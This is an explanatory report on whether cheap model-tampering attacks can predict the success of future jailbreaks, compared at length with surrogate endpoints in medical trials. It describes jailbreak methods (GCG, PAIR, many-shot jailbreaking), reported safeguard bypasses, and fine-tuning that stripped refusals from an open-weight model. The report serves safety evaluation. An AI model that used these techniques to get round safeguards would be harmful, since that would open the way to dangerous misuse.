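# When a cheap elicitation attack can stand in for unforeseen jailbreaks

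## Background: unforeseen jailbreaks, tampering attacks and surrogate endpoints

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help its developer meant it to withhold. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which include refusal training, unlearning (training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model) and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Before a release, evaluators attack these safeguards to see whether they hold. But people keep inventing jailbreaks while a model is in use, and evaluators cannot run attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

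To get around this, evaluators can tamper with the model itself, by retraining it for a few steps or disturbing its internal calculations, and see how readily the harmful behaviour returns. If it returns easily, they take that as a sign that future jailbreaks may also succeed. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) recommends the method in roughly these terms, as a proxy for kinds of prompt attack that evaluators do not yet know about. A proxy attack is an attack that takes few resources to run and whose success is used as a measure of how well other, untried attacks would succeed. The outcome is what the proxy attack should help predict, which here is the success of future jailbreaks on the deployed system.

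Medicine has relied on substitutes of this kind, called surrogate endpoints, for decades. Medical researchers have statistical methods for testing them and have documented cases where they were misleading.

### Why tests with prompts give only a lower bound

An elicitation attack is any procedure that tries to bring out behaviour or knowledge that a safeguard suppresses. An input-space attack is one that changes only what someone types into the model, and a jailbreak is the usual example. Evaluators often report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which the attack obtains the harmful behaviour.

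Suppose an evaluator tries ten thousand prompts, and the worst answer among them gives slight help with a weapon. The worst answer the model could give to any prompt at all is at least that bad, and may be much worse. Write h(x) for the harm in the answer to prompt x, A for the set of prompts tried and X for the set of all possible prompts. Then

(largest h(x) in A) ≤ (largest h(x) in X)

and the test gives no measure of the gap between the two. Further prompts can only push the left side up.

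Testing every possible input would close the gap, but there are far too many. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe (a token is a word or a piece of one). Meta's Llama 3, the model in their experiments, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which makes around 10¹⁰² such strings, compared with a common estimate of 10⁸⁰ particles. Real prompts can run to thousands of tokens.

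A large sample of attacks does not solve the problem either, because it gives a precise success rate only for the kinds of attack it contains. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, built by recombining known jailbreak techniques, against four leading models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attacker could develop one against Grok 4.5 for $58. FAR.AI found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker with the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to develop one. It warned that this result was "not a certificate of safety", because the two models had withstood only the attacks it ran.

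Attack methods also change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a shift from handwritten attacks to automated search, which first used the model's own gradients and later used other language models as attackers. Some attacks also depend on abilities that earlier models lacked. Many-shot jailbreaking, from 2024, puts hundreds of harmful examples into a single prompt, which is too long for earlier models to read. Tests of those models could not have included it, however many prompts the evaluator tried.

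A new jailbreak technique can turn up within days of a model's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. By June 12 the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around them, and it put the model under export controls. People disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with, thought the government's response was out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic then trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens conversations) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also wrote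 that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any model and that it expects people to find more.

Government testers have had the same experience on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. Safeguards had improved, and the expert effort needed for a jailbreak rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same institute, Davies (2025) reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models, which is still within reach of one determined person. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to test it) have since found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

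Developers can partly approximate unforeseen attacks by holding out some known ones, so that they play no part in building the safeguard or the proxy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. In the first, half of a fixed set of hostile prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. In the second, attackers conversed with the model and adapted to its answers, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones in training, and the model's improvement against them is better evidence than a test on familiar prompts. But an attack must be known before it can be held out, so even these tests may miss attacks invented later.

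### What each kind of attack changes

Prompt search changes only the input text. Che and colleagues ran five such attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and AutoPrompt swap tokens in a prompt, using the model's gradients to guess which swaps will help. Gradients, normally computed during training, show how a small change would affect the output. BEAST chooses tokens using the probabilities the model assigns them and needs no gradients. PAIR uses a second language model to write an attack and revise it based on the result. The fifth attack was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

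A tampering attack changes the model itself, either its weights (the numbers set during training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing and generating text).

Fine-tuning briefly resumes the model's training on a small set of examples. The examples may be harmful, such as hazardous biology papers or answers that comply with dangerous requests. They may also be harmless, and even Wikipedia text unrelated to the forbidden subject can be enough to weaken a safeguard. The attacker can adjust every weight or use LoRA, which trains a small add-on, leaves the original weights unchanged and takes less compute.

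Latent and embedding attacks leave the model's weights unchanged. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. An embedding attack adds a disturbance to the embeddings, and a latent attack adds one in a later layer. The attacker limits the disturbance's size and tunes it until the suppressed behaviour appears. Because the altered numbers need not match any real word, the attack can put the model into states that no typed prompt would produce.

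Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Engineers do this to make models smaller. It counts as an attack, even without harmful intent, because a safeguard may depend on the weights it removes.

### How cheap tampering is

Che and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes each attack took to develop. A forward pass runs an input through the model to produce an output, and a backward pass works back through the same calculation to obtain gradients.

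| Attack | What it changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Prompt | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | Prompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | Prompt | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | Prompt | 630 | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt | Prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding or latent attack | Activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | Weights | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, harmful or harmless data | Weights | 1–16 | 1–16 |

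On these figures the longest fine-tuning attack takes 16 forward passes and the shortest GCG attack 5,120, a ratio of 320.

The true ratio is probably smaller. Che and colleagues caution that passes do not translate neatly into computing operations, since the attacks used strings of different lengths. The passes also seem to be counted unevenly. The GCG figures exactly match 10 to 50 rounds with 512 candidate prompts each, which suggests that every candidate counts as a pass, whereas one fine-tuning pass handles a batch of 8 to 64 examples. The paper's list of settings also includes some fine-tuning runs of 25 to 50 steps over 400 examples, longer than the 16 steps in the table. If each example counts separately, those runs need several hundred forward passes and as many backward passes. That is still well under GCG's 5,120, but the ratio is no longer in the hundreds.

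Some tampering attacks also take more resources than some prompt attacks. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so an embedding attack uses about as much compute as 1,800 forward passes, which is close to PAIR and well above BEAST. The hand-written prompt needed no compute, only someone's time. The case that tampering takes fewer resources is strongest for fine-tuning and pruning, when they are compared with gradient-guided search or hours of expert work.

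The table also leaves out the access that tampering requires. An attacker or evaluator needs the model's weights, or at least a service that will fine-tune the model on request. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model's weights stay with the developer unless they leak, and an outside evaluator who has only the public interface cannot run most of these attacks. Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting more access. OpenAI encrypts the stored copies of GPT-6 Astra and restricts access to them inside the company, and a copy stripped of its safeguards would need at least as much protection. Larger models also require more compute per pass than those in the table, which all derive from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The added security and compute may be a modest burden for a developer testing its own model, but access is the main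 obstacle for everyone else.

### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

In a trial of a drug to prevent strokes, if one patient in a hundred has a stroke each year, a thousand patients followed for a year will have about ten, too few to tell whether the drug works. The trial would have to be much larger or longer. But blood pressure can be measured in every patient within weeks, and high blood pressure is a well-known cause of stroke, so the trial may measure blood pressure and infer the drug's effect on strokes.

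Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), a review of the statistics, uses definitions from a US National Institutes of Health working group. A clinical endpoint reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement intended to substitute for a clinical endpoint and expected to predict a treatment's benefit or harm. Using surrogates can make trials smaller and shorter, which saves companies money and gets new drugs to patients sooner.

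An evaluator of language models is in a similar position, with the extra difficulty that waiting for the real endpoint would mean releasing the model and counting the jailbreaks.

### How the two settings correspond

| Clinical trial | Test of a language model |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Safeguard |
| Patient | Harmful request |
| Trial | One safeguard under test, with the unprotected model as the comparison |
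| Surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | Success of the proxy attack |
| Survival, or freedom from stroke | Success of future jailbreaks (lower is better) |

The third row matters for the statistics. Weir and Taylor write Sᵢⱼ for the surrogate and Tᵢⱼ for the clinical endpoint of patient i in trial j, and the two subscripts lead to two questions. The first is whether, within a trial, patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the endpoint. The second is whether, across trials, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the endpoint. The first can be true of a surrogate even when the second is not.

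Both questions also apply to proxy attacks. Request-level association means that, under one safeguard, the requests that resist the proxy attack also resist other attacks. Safeguard-level association means that safeguards that reduce the proxy's success more also reduce the success of real jailbreaks more. An evaluator choosing between safeguards needs to know the safeguard-level association, which a study of a single safeguard cannot measure, however many requests it includes.

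An evaluator can give the model the same request with and without the safeguard, as often as the budget allows. This is an advantage over a clinical trial with two groups, where each patient gets either the drug or the comparison and nobody can observe how that patient would have done on the other.

The largest difference makes a proxy less reliable for jailbreaks than for medicine, because attackers look for ways around a safeguard. A drug that lowers blood pressure does not make the body adapt to cause a stroke some other way, so a relation between blood pressure and stroke that held in past trials has a fair chance of holding in the next. Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew how a defence worked could bypass most existing guardrails. The closest medical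 parallel may be antibiotic resistance, but bacteria acquire it by random mutation, while an attacker can read the developer's documentation. A safeguard therefore changes which jailbreaks people invent, and a proxy that tracked last year's attacks well may do worse on those designed to get past that safeguard.

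## How surrogate endpoints have failed in medicine

Surrogate endpoints have failed even in medicine, where no attacker is looking for a way around the treatment. In the cases below, doctors had good reasons to trust a measurement, and a drug improved it. Randomised trials later showed that patients given the drug were no better off than those who weren't, and in some cases that more of them died.

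### Antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. More than a quarter of a million Americans a year took encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs, according to *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012). Nobody had shown that the drugs prevented deaths, so researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out.

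The trial's design favored the surrogate. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 recruits and kept only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Those patients then received either a drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months, in which 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped using both drugs.

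The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. On these figures, the drugs multiplied the death rate by about 2.4, though reviews often say they tripled it. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, the kind of death the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so these milder events gave no warning. The researchers could not explain how the drugs had caused the deaths.

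The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that this trial also ended early, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

### Fluoride and bone density

Osteoporosis thins the bones, and people with thinner bones break them more often. Sodium fluoride makes bone denser, and doctors had prescribed it for almost 30 years before anyone ran a well-controlled trial. The National Academies' *Health Effects of Ingested Fluoride* describes one at the Mayo Clinic, in which 202 women with osteoporosis and earlier spinal fractures took either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. Bone density in the fluoride group rose by 35% in the lower spine and 12% at the neck of the thigh bone, but fell by 4% in the forearm.

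Despite the much denser spines, the rate of spinal fractures did not fall significantly. The fluoride group had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 in the placebo group. Most of these were incomplete breaks, but Lindsay (1990), in the editorial *Fluoride and Bone*, noted that the risk of a complete break had doubled. Fluoride enters the mineral crystals of bone and alters their size and structure, so the new bone was probably weaker than its density suggested. Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000), in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis*, reviewed the trials together and also found that fluoride did not reduce spinal fractures and that higher doses led to more fractures in other bones.

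### Torcetrapib, hormone therapy and cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Heart attacks are more common in people with high LDL cholesterol and less common in those with high HDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib raises HDL and lowers LDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between the particles. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 patients the established drug atorvastatin and added torcetrapib for half of them. After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9% in the patients taking torcetrapib.

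The researchers had planned to follow patients for four and a half years, but they stopped the trial after a median of 550 days on the advice of its safety board. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the others. Among patients on torcetrapib, 1.2% died from any cause, compared with 0.8% of the others.

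People still disagree about why torcetrapib did harm. It raised systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 5.4 mm Hg, so blood pressure was an obvious possible cause. But 1.5% of patients whose pressure rose by 2.5 mm Hg or less died, compared with 0.9% of those whose pressure rose further. Barter and colleagues also found signs of other side effects, and could not rule out that blocking CETP was harmful in itself. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a later review, argues that a side effect is an implausible explanation, because it would have had to cancel the large benefit doctors expected from the cholesterol changes and then cause the extra harm as well. This argument depends on how much benefit one expected. The review's stronger argument is that dalcetrapib, a related drug, did not reduce cardiovascular deaths even though it did not raise blood pressure, which suggests that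 raising HDL may not protect the heart.

Hormone therapy after menopause had even more evidence behind it. It improved cholesterol, and observational studies cited in *Randomized trial of estrogen plus progestin for secondary prevention* (1998) had found less coronary heart disease in women who took oestrogen. The paper reports the HERS trial, which followed for about four years 2,763 women who already had coronary disease. Oestrogen with progestin lowered LDL by 11% and raised HDL by 10%, but it did not prevent heart attacks or deaths from heart disease. Women on the hormones had more coronary events than the placebo group in the first year and fewer in the fourth and fifth. They also had more blood clots in their veins.

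A larger trial, the Women's Health Initiative, tested combined hormones in 16,608 women for an average of 5.2 years. A journal's summary of the results is titled *Oestrogen plus progestogen increased coronary heart disease and breast cancer events*. Oestrogen alone neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed the heart over seven years. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* gives a hazard ratio of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.16), where 1 means no difference. The observational studies and the cholesterol results had both suggested a benefit to the heart that these trials did not find. Women who chose to take hormones may have been healthier to begin with, which would explain the observational findings but not the cholesterol results.

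### Bevacizumab and tumour growth

Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival, the time until death from any cause, because it gives results sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it lengthened progression-free survival. Later studies found no effect on overall survival, and the FDA withdrew the approval (Institute for Progress, *Proxy Praxis*, 2025). Patients had put up with the side effects of an extra drug for a delay in tumour growth that did not lengthen their lives.

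The same essay describes the FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease. The agency approved the drug because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, even though several large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the manufacturer later took the drug off the market.

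### Why a better measurement may not mean a better outcome

The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets gave the best-known explanation of why surrogate endpoints fail in 1996, with the slogan "A correlate does not a surrogate make." They examined the causal relationships among the disease, the treatment, the surrogate and the patient's outcome. Fleming and Powers discuss the same causal pathways with later examples.

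A surrogate can go along with the outcome without being on the causal path to it. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both:

amount of virus → CD4 count
amount of virus → infection of the baby

A drug that raised a mother's CD4 count late in pregnancy without affecting the virus would improve the surrogate but not protect her baby from infection. Tumour markers such as prostate-specific antigen have the same weakness. They help doctors diagnose cancer and judge a patient's prospects, but the tumour is what kills the patient, and a drug could lower the marker without shrinking the tumour.

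A disease often causes harm through several pathways, and the surrogate lies on only one of them. A Swedish trial compared two whooping cough vaccines. One produced higher levels of the two antibodies that researchers had considered leading indicators of protection, but it cut cases by only 58%, compared with 85% for the other. The more effective vaccine contained additional components of the bacterium, and the immune response to those probably made the difference.

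A surrogate can also make a good treatment look useless if the treatment works without changing the surrogate. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that cannot kill certain bacteria properly. When researchers planned a trial of interferon for these children, they seriously considered measuring bacterial killing instead of infections, because the trial could then be smaller and shorter. In the end they counted infections, and found that interferon cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing.

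Surrogates are most dangerous when a treatment causes harm that the surrogate doesn't reflect. Patients with kidney failure tend to have a low hematocrit, the share of their blood made up of red cells. In a trial, 1,233 such patients received epoetin, which stimulates red cell production, at either a standard dose or a high dose meant to bring their hematocrit up to normal. Within each group, patients with a higher hematocrit died less often. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, in part because it made blood clots more likely. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox.

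Even a surrogate on the main causal path can mislead if nobody knows how large a change a patient needs, or how soon. After a heart attack, clot-dissolving drugs save lives by restoring blood flow. Reteplase restored full flow within an hour in 51% of patients, compared with 37% for the older drug alteplase, and it was still ahead at 90 minutes. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, slightly more died on reteplase, 7.43% compared with 7.22%. Researchers then went back to the earlier blood-flow data and saw that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes, 27% to 39%. Perhaps the first half hour mattered most, but researchers could not have learned that from the blood-flow trial.

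This account explains failures better than it predicts them. It fits fluoride well, because the drug changed the quality of bone as well as the quantity. Fleming and Powers attribute both the CAST deaths and torcetrapib's failure to harmful effects outside the surrogate's path, but the trial investigators did not settle on a mechanism. If HDL does not protect the heart at all, torcetrapib is instead a case where the surrogate was not on the causal path. Experts can study the same trial for years and still disagree about which causal link was missing. Fleming and Powers accept that doctors rarely understand a disease and a drug well enough to validate a surrogate by reasoning alone, and they recommend collecting many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

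### Surrogates that have held up

Researchers have done this for several surrogates, and some passed. After surgery for colon cancer, many patients receive adjuvant treatment, which is further treatment to stop the cancer from returning. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, count it as a good surrogate for overall survival in this setting, citing an analysis of 20,898 patients in 18 randomised trials. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, also count it as a success, but specifically for treatments built around the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil. The short causal path probably helps, because once a surgeon has removed the tumour, the cancer can still kill the patient mainly by returning.

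Disease-free survival also works as a surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive early breast cancer, for drugs that target the HER2 protein. Using eight trials with 21,480 patients, Buyse and colleagues report that the drugs' effects on disease-free survival accounted for 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival (R² = 0.85). They left out one trial that did not fit the pattern. About 6 years pass before a fifth of these patients have relapsed or died, and about 13 before a fifth have died, so a trial that uses the surrogate might finish in half the time.

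The evidence for blood pressure, the surrogate in the earlier stroke example, comes from trials with some 500,000 patients in total. Researchers checked each class of drug separately, from diuretics to beta blockers, in case one class had harmful effects that the others lacked. Fleming and Powers report that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly.

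Bone density has regained acceptance as a surrogate for fractures since the fluoride trial. A group of academics pooled the records of more than 150,000 participants in 50 trials and found that drugs which increased density more also prevented more fractures. According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, fluoride was an exception because it changed the chemistry of the bone mineral itself, whereas nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone, and the bone they preserve or add is sound. On December 19, 2025, the FDA (2025) accepted the change in hip bone density over 24 months as a substitute for fractures in trials of drugs for women with osteoporosis after menopause. The pooled analysis needed no new trials, but the decision still came twelve years after the group was founded, and the group spent much of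 that time obtaining data from the companies that held it.

Progression-free survival has had more mixed results. The Institute for Progress says it predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but has little validity in breast cancer. The colorectal claim is now out of date. Buyse and colleagues cite an R² of 0.98 from 10 early colorectal trials with 1,744 patients, but only 0.46 from a later set of 22 trials with 16,762 patients. In the early trials, patients whose cancer had progressed could get only fluorouracil-based treatment. The disease and the measurement stayed the same, but doctors later had more treatments to offer such patients, so what happened after progression had more influence on how long they lived.

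### Three lessons for evaluating safeguards

A surrogate can correlate strongly with an outcome across patients and still fail to predict a drug's effect on that outcome. When breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no cancer left, which is called a pathological complete response. Cortazar and colleagues, cited by Buyse and colleagues, analysed 12 trials with 11,955 patients and found that those with a complete response had less than half the risk of relapse or death of those without one. But when they compared the trials with one another, a drug's effect on complete responses gave almost no information about its effect on relapses (R² = 0.03). One reason is that patients with less dangerous tumours tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they take.

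A proxy attack could mislead an evaluator in the same way. Suppose that, under one safeguard, jailbreaks fail on the same requests as fine-tuning. This association across requests might arise only because the model knows little about some of the subjects and cannot give harmful help with them under any attack. It would not show that a safeguard that does better against fine-tuning will also do better against jailbreaks.

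A surrogate endpoint also has to be validated separately for each disease, class of treatment and outcome. Lower LDL had reliably indicated benefit with statins such as atorvastatin, and developers then trusted cholesterol measurements for a class of drug that worked differently. Fleming and Powers trace the failure of torcetrapib to this mistake. DeMets and colleagues give the same warning about checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. In 24 trials of these drugs, the effect on survival had a modest correlation of 0.57 with the effect on tumour shrinkage, and a correlation of 0.42 with the effect on progression-free survival. Checkpoint inhibitors can keep working for a long time, so measurements made in the first months miss much of their effect.

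Language model safeguards such as refusal training, unlearning and input filters differ from one another as much as statins differ from torcetrapib. An evaluator who found that a fine-tuning attack ranks refusal-trained models correctly should check that it also ranks models protected by unlearning correctly before using it on them. The later colorectal trials suggest retesting the attack from time to time even for the same kind of safeguard, because attackers' other options also change.

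Only outcome data exposed these failures. Doctors gave encainide and flecainide to hundreds of thousands of people without noticing the extra deaths. Heart attack survivors are at high risk anyway, so a doctor couldn't tell whether the drug had caused a particular patient's death. Counting deaths against a comparison group revealed the harm within ten months. Many researchers still do without this check. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials. In 17% of them the main outcome was a surrogate, and only a third of those trials discussed whether it was valid. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them the reviewers found no published pooled analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects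 on patients, and only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong links.

An evaluator cannot count jailbreaks that do not exist yet, but can check a proxy attack against held-out attacks, run on models with and without each safeguard, and against a record of the jailbreaks people find after release. Until one of these checks is done, the proxy attack is an unvalidated surrogate, as extra heartbeats were for death before CAST.

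## Stating what the proxy attack is supposed to predict

Before checking a proxy attack against any outcome, an evaluator has to write down which outcome it should predict. Drug trials fix the endpoint and the length of follow-up in advance, so that three-year survival on one drug isn't compared with two-year survival on another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak research often makes similarly mismatched comparisons.

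Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. Huang and colleagues drew 392 answers to each request for their own attack and kept the one that looked most harmful, but drew only one answer for GCG. The two figures measure different things, because a request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests.

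### What a complete claim contains

A claim about a proxy attack should start with the harmful behaviour and a rule for deciding which answers count. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "political activities" requests in a published set of harmful prompts and found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The judge that applies the rule, usually another language model, also makes mistakes. In a worked example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. But its errors are mostly missed harmful answers for one model and mostly harmless answers marked as harmful for the other, so it measures harmful answer rates of 46% and 60%. The same problem could distort a test of a proxy attack, because a fine-tuned model may write clumsier answers than a jailbroken one, and the judge may misread them more often.

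The mix of requests also matters if the claim is about average harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on each topic by how often people ask about it. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of sexual requests. Self-harm made up 0.05% of a collection of real conversations and sexual content made up 5.93%, so a sevenfold difference in failure rate becomes about an 800-fold difference in expected failures. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.) This weighting suits everyday harms better than rare catastrophic ones, where even one successful attack may be unacceptable.

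A claim also needs to specify the attacker's level of access and effort, because a safeguard that stops a novice may not stop a well-funded team. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical developer worried about novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts a novice's attempt as serious if they spend more than two weeks on it.

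The same developer forecasts risk only one month ahead because it assumes it can notice and fix a weakness within a month. A one-year forecast would need evidence that attack methods will not change much in that time. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, says one of the field's riskiest untested assumptions is that results on a fixed set of attacks represent safety.

The evaluator must also choose between the bare model and the full deployment. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that uses refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks and daily patches. Fine-tuning the model tests only the refusal training. It may show what an attacker could get once a prompt has passed the classifiers, but not how hard it is to get past them. The developer measures some safeguards separately for a similar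 reason. During the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts after offences that would normally lead to a ban, and the developer adds the time they would have lost to their score.

Finally, the claim may concern the average future jailbreak or the best one. The best one usually matters more because people share jailbreaks that work, but it is also harder to predict. *Auto-ART* cites research on image classifiers in which average robustness improved while worst-case robustness stayed below random guessing.

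With all of this filled in, a claim might read as follows:

> If fine-tuning attack F succeeds on at most 30% of these 200 virology requests, no jailbreak that a novice with $30,000 and two weeks finds within a month of release will succeed on more than 30% of them. This prediction applies to the model's answers before any output filter acts.

Later jailbreaks could prove this claim wrong, which makes it possible to test.

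### Three uses of a tampering attack

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so tampering is itself the threat. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it further on biology problems with a web browser, and on 264 hacking challenges.

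The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The hacking training helped little, since the original model had never refused those tasks. Overall the altered models scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" risk level in either field.

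These tests measured the outcome directly, so there was no surrogate to validate. They still gave only a lower bound, because a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. The same reasoning applies to models that customers can fine-tune through a paid service and to closed models whose weights leak.

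For a closed model that outsiders can only prompt, the tampering attack becomes a proxy for jailbreaks. In the biology comparisons of the gpt-oss study, for example, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 trained only to be helpful as an upper bound on what an adversary could get from the normal version by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. This assumes that jailbreaks would get no more from the normal version than the helpful-only version gives, and it needs a kind of evidence that the tests on gpt-oss did not need.

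A proxy can serve as an upper bound, as in that example, or it can rank safeguards and predict how well jailbreaks will do against them. An attack can be good at either without being good at the other. Here are invented results for five safeguards and two proxy attacks:

| Safeguard | Success of future jailbreaks | Success of proxy 1 | Success of proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 85% |
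| B | 30% | 10% | 95% |
| C | 40% | 15% | 80% |
| D | 50% | 20% | 85% |
| E | 60% | 25% | 90% |

Proxy 1 ranks the safeguards in the correct order. If the pattern holds for new safeguards, an evaluator can also predict the jailbreak rate by doubling the proxy's rate and adding 10 points. But the proxy's rate is not an upper bound on the jailbreak rate. Against safeguard A, the proxy succeeds 5% of the time, while jailbreaks succeed 20% of the time.

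Proxy 2 is above the jailbreak rate for all five safeguards, so it works as an upper bound in these data. But its correlation with the jailbreak rate is exactly zero, and an evaluator who picked the safeguard with the lowest proxy rate would choose C, which is third best. The bound is also too loose to show that any safeguard keeps jailbreaks below 50%, though two of the five do so by a wide margin.

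### Substitutes for an attack that does not exist yet

The validation data cannot contain an unforeseen attack, whichever use the evaluator has in mind. Researchers on image classifiers faced this problem before language models became widely used. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) set aside six attacks for testing only, including ones that add artificial fog or snow to a picture. They trained models to resist L∞, the field's standard attack, which can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount.

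Their scores compare a model's accuracy under an attack with that of the best models trained against that same attack, which would score 100:

| Size of L∞ attack used in training | Score against L∞ | Mean score against the six set-aside attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

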